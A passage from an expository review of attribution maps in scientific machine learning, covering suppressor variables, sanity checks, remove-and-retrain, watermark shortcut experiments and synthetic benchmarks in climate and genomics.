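and without false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features require about 20,000 runs. For very small changes the gradient is enough. In genomics, in silico mutagenesis is already a direct query of this kind.

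### Features that only cancel noise

Scientists also use maps to find out which features carry information about the target. Here a map can mislead even if it describes the model perfectly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors that record brain activity. One sensor picks up the brain signal z together with the heartbeat d, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The target y is the brain signal:

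y = z, x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d,

where z and d are independent. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y, because it contains only the heartbeat. On its own, x₁ gives an imperfect prediction, because the heartbeat obscures the signal. Together they give a perfect one:

x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z = y.

The best model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, although x₂ by itself contains no information about y. A feature like x₂, which helps the model only by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

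Suppose z = 1 and d = 3, so the sensors read 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are +4 and −3, which add up to the correct prediction of 1. Because the model is linear, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline all give these scores. If the heartbeat term changes to d = −3 while the brain signal stays the same, the sensors read −2 and −3, and the contributions become −2 and +3. The prediction is still 1, but both scores have changed sign because of the heartbeat, which is unrelated to the target.

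Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Ranking features by score does not help, because in another of their examples the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, generalise the example to two features whose noise is only partly shared. If the noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weights of the best classifier have the ratio

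w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

Any correlation therefore gives the suppressor a nonzero weight, which grows as the informative feature gets noisier. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does pixel flipping, a common faithfulness test that removes features and records the drop in accuracy. Removing the suppressor reduces accuracy, so the test would appear to confirm the map.

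A suppressor can be an ordinary variable such as age. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust each reading for what is normal in a patient that old. A map would then give age a high score, and a doctor might mistake age for a risk factor.

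The natural reply is that the map is right about the model and wrong only as a claim about the world. The model does subtract x₂, and if that sensor failed, the model's predictions would be wrong. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both explanations that describe only the model and explanations that also reflect correlations in the data. They argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs scores that describe the bank's model. In their experiment, changing applicants' features in the order of these scores lowered the predicted risk of default faster than using scores that also reflected correlations. For a biologist looking for the genes that affect a drug response, the scores that reflected correlations worked better. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they recovered more of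 the 40.

This reply succeeds, but it is less useful to scientists than it seems. Shapley values that respect correlations still give the suppressor, x₂, a score. If z and d follow the same bell curve around zero, x₁ = 4 by itself suggests that z is 2, and x₂ by itself suggests 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the sensors can be added gives contributions of +1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" x₂. Editing x₂ alone changes the output, but a harder heartbeat changes both sensors together and leaves the output the same. A high score for a scanner setting could therefore mean that the network relies on it as a shortcut or that it corrects for it, and these call for opposite responses. The reply also assumes that the map describes the model, which is doubtful for photographs in which conspicuous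 shapes attract high scores whatever the model has learned, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature salience*.

Some methods give suppressors a score of zero by using the data as well as the model. The simplest is the Pattern method of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, x₂ has a covariance of Cov(d, z) = 0 with the output, while x₁ has a covariance equal to the variance of z. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model near one input, then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output among similar cases.

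They illustrate it with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a target that is positive when the signals have the same sign. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. Gradients and LIME give x₃ a nonzero score, whereas PatternLocal gives it zero. The example also shows a weakness in the standard proposed by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, which requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the target. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is individually associated with the target, because each signal is informative only in combination with the other. A strict test of single features would therefore reject both, along with the suppressor x₃. Many scientific problems involve such combinations, so the standard needs to apply to groups of features as well.

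Correlation also causes problems when every feature is informative. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, the order of two correlated features with equal effects flipped about half the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, and scores for groups of features can succeed. Neighbouring grid points in a climate map are strongly correlated, so these results favour scoring a region of ocean as a unit, whether or not the region has a name.

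### From a perfect model to the phenomenon

The sensor model predicts y without error, and its two weights describe it completely, but the brain does not produce its signal by subtracting a heartbeat. This is a small example of the gap that Oh and Jin say remains even with perfect reliability and faithfulness. They support their claim with three cases, and in each the model agrees with the phenomenon over a wider range than in the last.

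An attribution map can accurately show which features a network uses without showing whether those features will remain predictive outside the training data. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The maps highlighted the lungs but also the letters that mark left and right, which differed between the sources of positive and negative images. The networks did rely on the letters, since swapping them between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not distinguish the letters from signs of disease, which required knowledge of radiology and of where the data came from.

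Oh and Jin next consider a spurious feature that predicts the disease in every population anyone can test, such as how the patient is positioned for the X-ray. If signs of disease and a particular position always occur together, a model that uses the signs and a model that uses the position make identical predictions, and validation on more data cannot distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would. Researchers could create such an image by editing, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way, but either approach requires some knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice.

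Oh and Jin understate what a map can add here. Although the two models have identical test results, a faithful map would highlight different things for each, and a radiologist could notice the difference. But the map cannot show that positioning is not part of the disease.

Even when a model matches the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no spurious feature, different internal steps could produce the same outputs. For the gene with two interchangeable binding sites, one network could add the strengths of the sites and cap the total at 1. Another could calculate how far the total falls short of 1 and subtract that shortfall from 1. Both networks always give the same answer, so they are equally reliable, and an accurate description of either is equally faithful. Reliability and faithfulness therefore cannot be used to tell which network, if either, works as the cell does. A scientist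 who happened to have the right one would believe something true only by luck, which Oh and Jin do not count as knowledge.

How much this matters depends on what the scientist wants to know. DNA is a cause of gene activity, so a model that was right for every possible sequence would predict the effect of every mutation, whatever its internal steps, and only the mechanism would remain unknown. Brain sensor readings, by contrast, are effects of the brain signal. Interference in the second sensor would change the model's output without changing the signal, so even a perfect model would not show what happens when someone intervenes.

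One possible solution is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that its parts correspond to parts of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world, but they argue that the explanation does not discover the structure, because the designer put it there. The correspondence also extends only to the level of detail that the designer specified.

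Oh and Jin take a distinction from the philosopher Emily Sullivan that makes it easier to state what a scientist can claim from a map. A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation identifies the one that does. According to Oh and Jin, a reliable model and a faithful map can never establish a how-actually explanation by themselves. Even a how-possibly explanation needs outside support, such as a fit with existing theory, evidence from a better-understood system or a way to test it.

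Sullivan is more optimistic about opaque models. In her account, as Oh (2024) presents it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, the main obstacle to understanding is uncertainty about the link between model and phenomenon, not the difficulty of following the model's inner workings. Scientific evidence for that link can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one. Hui and colleagues took a step in that direction with their El Niño forecasts by testing the pattern from their map in a separate physical model of the ocean. This test provided evidence from outside the network, though still from a model.

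Freiesleben and colleagues, whom Oh also draws on, propose basing conclusions on the behaviour of the whole model, since a network's individual weights represent nothing in the world. The scientist would choose measures of that behaviour to match a question about the world. One such measure is the model's average prediction at each value of a feature, taken over the cases that really have that value. For the heartbeat sensor, this average is the same at every value of x₂, which correctly shows that x₂ carries no information about the brain signal.

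This is a sound answer to the suppressor problem. It supports conclusions about associations, since a reliable model can show how a target varies with a feature across a population. It does not conflict with Oh and Jin, who object to conclusions about causes and mechanisms.

Oh (2024) goes further, arguing that explanations of opaque models can contribute to scientific knowledge even if they only approximate the model. He argues that scientists have always learned from deliberate simplifications, and that an approximate explanation is acceptable if scientists state its limits and test what it suggests. In his main example, Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained pancreatic tissue. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue. The explanations also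 highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

The measurement supports the association without relying on the network or the map, but it does not show that fat cells damage their neighbours, as the finding suggests. That mechanism remains a how-possibly explanation until someone tests it experimentally. Oh's defence and his later paper with Jin agree more than their titles suggest, since both make the value of an explanation depend on evidence from outside the model. Oh acknowledges that he relies mainly on this one case, and he does not say how close an approximation has to be.

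## Experiments on whether maps show what the model learned

Experiments can partly test how closely a map describes its network. Nobody has the correct map for a large trained network, but researchers can change the network's weights, training data or input and see whether the map responds as it should.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the two best-known tests of this kind. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the top layer (the one nearest the output) and working down until every layer was random, and computed a new map after each layer. The network gradually loses everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what it learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network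 until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive maps. Those maps hardly changed as the weights were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

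In the Integrated Gradients and input times gradient maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline survived the randomisation of several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores became random almost at once. The outline survives because these methods multiply a slope by the input, so the scores tend to follow the input's pattern whatever the slope. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this happens regardless of the model's weights. They also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text, so they may not transfer to DNA either.

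Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later criticised the tests themselves, pointing out that a sound method can produce the same map for an untrained network and a trained one. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network responds to it and a trained one should too. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which training should change the map. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Maps for a network without this training covered both halves. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, as did the plain gradient.

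The opposite problem is that useless maps can pass. Researchers often measure the change between two maps with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method whose output is pure noise does extremely well, because its covariance is about zero and so the similarity is very low. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

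Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the grass can't affect the network's output, whatever the weights above them, and a faithful map will keep giving it a low score. When they tested the maps by covering parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still includes weight randomisation and describes a version that starts with the bottom layers.

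Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Given Yona and Greenfeld's examples, even "necessary" is too strong when a researcher has tested only one task.

### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests, such as pixel flipping, change the input but not the network. The researcher removes the highest-scoring features first and records how fast the output falls. A steep fall suggests that the map found features the network relies on. An insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and adds the highest-scoring features first. If the map is good, the output should rise quickly.

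To remove a feature, however, the researcher must replace it with something. A photograph with hundreds of grey holes is unlike the training data, so the output may fall only because the input is unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to address this. The researcher removes the top-scoring features from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy, repeating this five times for each method and each amount removed. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, a drop in accuracy means that information has been lost. On artificial data, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

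Some popular methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs. When Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation selected the pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing the pixels selected by Grad-CAM affected accuracy much more.

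Part of this gap comes from the shape of the maps. When the same study smoothed another method's maps, that method's result improved to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise found a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. If the removed pixels are scattered, a new network can infer them from their neighbours, but it cannot do this when a whole patch is removed.

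Retraining also makes redundant features look unimportant. If a gene's two interchangeable binding sites always occurred together, a network trained without one would predict just as well from the other, and the test would count the deleted site as unimportant. Suppressor variables cause the opposite error, as they do in pixel flipping.

The retrained network is also a different network from the original, so it is unclear exactly what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is more informative about whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than about the particular model. That may suit a scientist who is more interested in the phenomenon than in the model. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) used the test on brain recordings from autistic and non-autistic participants, and compared removal guided by the maps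 with random removal. The random comparison is essential because removing almost any part of the input hurts performance somewhat.

### A ranking on climate maps

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied such tests to climate science. They trained two networks to predict the decade of a one-year map of air temperature with 144 × 95 grid points. One network was convolutional, and the other was fully connected, which means it treated the grid points as a plain list. The temperature maps came from 40 simulations of 1920 to 2080 by one climate model. For the 2068 map from one simulation, Deep SHAP and the z-rule of LRP gave opposite signs to some of the same areas, so the choice of method could change the scientific conclusion.

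To put different tests on one scale, Bommer and colleagues borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting:

skill = (method's score − random map's score) / (perfect score − random map's score).

A skill score of 0 means a map is no better than a random one, and 1 is perfect. One deletion test replaced up to half of the grid points, starting with the highest-scoring, and counted how often the predicted decade stayed the same. The randomisation test disturbed the weights one layer at a time. The comparison included two methods related to SmoothGrad: NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the input.

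| Test, fully connected network | Strongest methods | Weakest methods |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete grid points | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP z-rule (skill up to 0.6) | Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad, FusionGrad |
| Disturb the weights | Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad, FusionGrad (skill up to 0.99) | LRP alpha-beta rule |
| Add slight noise to the input | All similar (0.85 to 0.93) | – |

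The first two rows rank the methods in nearly opposite order, and the definitions of the methods explain much of this. A deletion test measures what a feature contributes compared with a replacement value, which is what the contribution methods estimate. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity methods are bound to score lower on it. Multiplying by the input keeps part of a contribution map fixed when the weights change, which lowers its randomisation score. The ranking therefore does not show that gradients describe the network badly, because they measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

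Both patterns also held for the convolutional network, although Deep SHAP's deletion score fell there. For this task, Bommer and colleagues chose the z-rule and suggested using SmoothGrad alongside it.

Bommer and colleagues also checked whether the maps concentrated on the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known feature of climate change. Every method had low skill. The methods may have missed the region, or the networks may not have relied on it. The team suspects that the box it drew to mark the region was in the wrong place or the wrong size.

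### The watermark experiment

Planting a clue in the training data gives a more direct test, because the researcher knows what the network had a chance to learn. Clark and colleagues did this in 2026 with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent logo as a watermark to the upper part of some pictures and prepared three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help tell them apart. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained five convolutional networks on each of five random splits of the data.

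They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUROC on confounded test images | On balanced images | On images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

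The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks had learned the shortcut. An attribution map that reveals shortcuts should therefore give the watermark far more importance in these networks than in the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation), Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that each factor explained.

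| Method | R² for watermark present or absent | R² for confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The confounded networks gave the watermark slightly more importance than the balanced ones did, but the difference was far too small for anyone to recognise a shortcut from a map. The ratio was highest in networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's novelty therefore has some effect, though for most methods much less than its presence. An edge detector, which uses no information from the network, also highlighted the watermark.

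Using the same LRP settings as a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, Clark and colleagues found that the maps highlight a watermark whether or not it is a shortcut. The 2019 study reported that maps for a network that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than the other. Researchers have often cited this as proof that attribution can expose shortcuts. The network may well have relied on the watermark, but the map alone was weak evidence that it did.

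How widely the result applies depends partly on the design. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which may have discarded the part of the map that training affects most. In the 2018 randomisation tests, the signs of Integrated Gradients scores changed with the weights, while the pattern of absolute values persisted. In a confounded network, for instance, the watermark might consistently count towards "dog", but absolute values would not show whether it counted for or against that label.

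The default settings also affect the results. Several of the methods measured contributions relative to an input of zeros, which was a black image in this experiment, and the watermark was light. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high values, the pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. For these methods, much of the effect looks like the baseline problem that Mamalakis and colleagues found in climate maps. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra importance, perhaps because they respond to edges.

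The maps may also be correct to give the watermark some importance. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when half the test pictures had them (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to cancel the watermark's effect on the animal underneath. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that users cannot tell a shortcut from a harmless mark than that the maps ignore the network.

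The experiment used everyday photographs and one type of convolutional network, and it did not measure how much importance the cats and dogs received. In a second experiment, the same team changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles and got similar results for every method except Deconvolution. The concern also applies to some scientific data. Clark and colleagues mention brain lesions and cancerous cells, which often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map that highlights a lesion may look right only because the lesion is conspicuous.

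### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users, unlike Clark and colleagues, do not know where to look. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To reproduce this situation, they trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same clue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

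When the test image contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps usually marked it. On hand X-rays, their structural similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But someone who does not suspect a tag may never look at an image that has one, and maps of other images cannot highlight it. For three of the four methods, the faulty networks' maps of images without the tag differed from those of normal networks (similarity 0.32 to 0.42), but the difference did not reveal the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But a scientist often has only one network and no normal network to compare it with.

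The maps also gave false positives. When Adebayo and colleagues gave normal networks an image with a tag, the maps highlighted the tag, and their similarity to the map expected from a faulty network ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. This happened with both medical images and photographs, and the later watermark result was similar. Background blur was hard to detect from the maps, even for someone looking for it.

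In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 among those who saw only predictions, and no group clearly rejected them. With a warning, the SmoothGrad group's median was still 3. Only people who saw results from TCAV, a method that tests how much a named concept affects the prediction, rejected a faulty classifier, with a median of 2. This supports the case for naming concepts, but someone has to think of tags before TCAV can test for them.

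### Comparing a finding with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that all such findings need a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. An uncorrected analysis linked the model's internal activity to whether a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on that activity did better than chance.

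A correction for multiple comparisons removes both the salmon result and this one. It is not enough in harder cases, where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with what a random network gives. The paper therefore recommends comparing a finding with what the same analysis gives on random networks. For an attribution map, a researcher could express the finding as a number, such as the share of importance in the equatorial Pacific, and calculate it for the trained network and for B networks with the same architecture and random weights. If k of the random networks score at least as high, then

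p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The test requires no retraining and, unlike the 2018 checks, assesses one finding instead of a whole method. The paper's demonstration used classifiers trained on internal activity, so the test's value for attribution maps in science still needs testing.

A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, so passing a test would not make an explanation unique. In such cases, the paper recommends that researchers report the whole set.

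The comparison also has to suit the claim. Comparing against a network with random weights tests whether a finding depends on training at all. Testing whether a map highlights a watermark because it is a shortcut requires a network trained on balanced data, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, and someone has to suspect the watermark before building one. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Many scientific uses of maps are exploratory, provided that someone then tests the hypothesis without relying on the map.

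## Tests on synthetic scientific problems with known answers

Scrambling weights, deleting pixels and planting watermarks test a map indirectly, by whether it changes when it should. To score a map directly, researchers need the correct map, and they can have one if they invent the problem themselves. The usual construction makes the output a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d), with Cᵢ(0) = 0.

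Each Cᵢ can be highly nonlinear, and so can F. But the features never interact, so relative to a baseline of zero, feature i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), whatever values the other features have. For example, if F = 2x₁ + x₂², the correct scores at (1, −3) are 2 and 9. The researcher generates many inputs, computes F for each, trains a network until its predictions nearly match F, and compares the network's attribution maps with the correct ones.

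### A made-up climate

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* applies this construction to sea temperatures. Each input is a synthetic global map of monthly temperature anomalies (departures from the average for the time of year) at 458 grid points. The team generated a million of these maps at random, using the correlations between places found in real observations. Each Cᵢ consists of straight pieces that meet at five break points, one of them at zero, so warm and cold anomalies at the same place can have effects of different sizes, as El Niño and La Niña do on weather outside the tropics. Neighbouring points have similar functions.

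A fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained on 900,000 of the input maps, explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output for the other 100,000, while linear regression explained only 65%. The team correlated each method's attribution maps with the correct ones. The average correlation was about 0.8 for input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the z-rule of LRP, and almost 0 for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

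That zero correlation reflects what the gradient measures and is no evidence against it, as with the ranking by Bommer and colleagues. At (1, −3) in the small example above, the gradient is (2, −6). The x₂ component is negative because raising x₂ from −3 towards 0 lowers the output, even though x₂ accounts for most of that output. Temperature anomalies are negative about as often as positive, so slopes and contributions have opposite signs about half the time. Even a perfect map of F's slopes would therefore correlate at around 0 with the correct contributions.

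The alpha-beta rule of LRP has a different fault. Since its scores all take the sign of the prediction, one might expect it to leave out features that pushed the other way, but it often includes them. In one test map the Atlantic lowered the output, and the rule gave the whole ocean positive scores. A small made-up network shows how this can happen:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, 2x₁), h₃ = max(0, 3x₂), output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

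At (1, 1) the hidden units are 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 2. The first feature adds 1 through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂, so it contributes −1, and the second contributes +3. The alpha-beta rule ignores h₂, because h₂ enters the output with a minus sign, and divides the output of 2 between h₁ and h₃ in the ratio 1 to 3. The resulting scores are +0.5 and +1.5, so the first feature appears to have raised the output when it lowered it. The z-rule gives the correct values, −1 and +3. The alpha-beta rule did highlight only the features with positive contributions when the team applied it to a linear model, where each feature has a single route to the output.

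### Shapes and atmospheric rivers

Where spatial patterns matter, many geoscientists use convolutional networks instead. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a test for these networks. Each image has 65 × 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames in random positions. The network has to decide which shape covers more area. If every pixel in a square counts as +1 and every pixel in a circle as −1, the sum is the difference in area, and its sign gives the answer. In one test image the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180, so the sum was +90. The network trained on 450,000 images and classified just over 99% of new ones correctly.

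| Method | Correlation with the correct map, sea temperatures | Correlation with the correct map, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP z-rule | About 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP alpha-beta rule | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LRP composite rule | Not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 |

The composite rule uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. The z-rule gets the signs right, and the alpha-beta rule keeps the map smooth. Maps from Integrated Gradients and related methods mostly had the right signs, but the scores varied erratically within each frame. Mamalakis and colleagues put this down partly to gradient shattering, the noisiness of gradients in deep networks.

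The correct map is less certain here than for sea temperatures. Whether a pixel counts as +1 or −1 depends on the shape around it, so no pixel has its own function. A network might recognise squares mainly by their corners, and an uneven map could then describe the network accurately but score poorly. The composite rule may lead partly because its maps are smooth, which helps them match a correct map made of uniform blocks.

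The same study tested what happens when the units of the input change. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which changed the frames to 0 and the background to −1, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Deep SHAP hardly changed, but input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and most LRP rules now gave the inside of the frames a score of zero. A network trained from scratch on the shifted images gave much the same maps. This is the baseline problem again, which Integrated Gradients can avoid with a baseline of −1 but input times gradient cannot. Scientists make this kind of shift when they change from raw temperatures to anomalies.

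Mamalakis and colleagues then looked for the same faults in a realistic task. Experts had marked the atmospheric rivers on 456 days of climate simulations. The team cut each day's map into six pieces and trained a network to tell from winds and moisture whether a piece contained no river, one, or at least two. The network was about twice as deep as the one for shapes and classified 62% of new pieces correctly. For one piece with two rivers, the attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z-rule were too noisy to interpret. The composite rule, Deep SHAP and the alpha-beta rule all highlighted the winds around both rivers, though the alpha-beta rule gave only positive scores.

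The team concluded that the network had based its answer on the rivers. That is plausible, but this task has no correct map to check it against, and the team itself notes that the network may well have used something outside the rivers. Preferring the maps that look like rivers relies on the subjective judgement that the synthetic test was meant to replace. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that shattering, which was a nuisance in the shapes network, can make several popular methods useless in a deeper one.

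### Noise in DNA gradients

Networks that read DNA have a source of noise of their own. The four numbers that encode the base at each position, a single 1 and three 0s, always add up to 1. The gradient measures the effect of raising one of the four while the others stay fixed, and this breaks the sum. No sequence corresponds to such an input, so nothing in the training data constrains what the network does there. Suppose that at one position a network happened to include the extra term

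5 × (A + C + G + T − 1).

For every real sequence the term is zero and no prediction changes, but it adds 5 to all four gradients.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this kind of noise by subtracting the average over the four bases at each position:

corrected G_b = G_b − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) / 4.

The valid inputs lie on a flat surface, and the subtraction removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to it. If the gradients for A, C, G and T are (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6), their average is 0.75 and the corrected values are (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15). If the sequence has an A here, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.15, so a position that looked important turns out to be minor. The correction preserves the differences between bases, and the estimated effect of a mutation depends only on those differences.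 Changing A to T changes the gradient-based estimate of the output by −0.3 both before and after the correction.

To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 random sequences of 200 bases and planted known motifs in them. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a core set for five proteins. Motifs in the negative class came from a pool containing the core set and 100 other motifs. Because core motifs could appear in both classes, the networks had to learn combinations of motifs. The team trained four kinds of convolutional network, each from 50 random starting points, and used three similarity measures to compare their attribution maps with the planted motifs. The correction consistently improved maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of Integrated Gradients.

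The noise was common. In a deep network, 20% to 40% of the positions in each map had gradients at more than 30° to the surface of valid inputs, and 5% to 15% had gradients at more than 60°, compared with about 82° in the worked example. The proportions were similar in networks trained on real protein-binding data. Majdandzic and colleagues rarely saw the correction make a map worse. They recommend always applying it, which takes one line of code, but warn that it removes only this source of noise. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it gives the network only real sequences.

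The planted motifs show where the information is in the data, but a network can often classify a sequence from only some of them. An attribution map that correctly leaves out the motifs the network doesn't use then gets a lower score.

### Planted peaks

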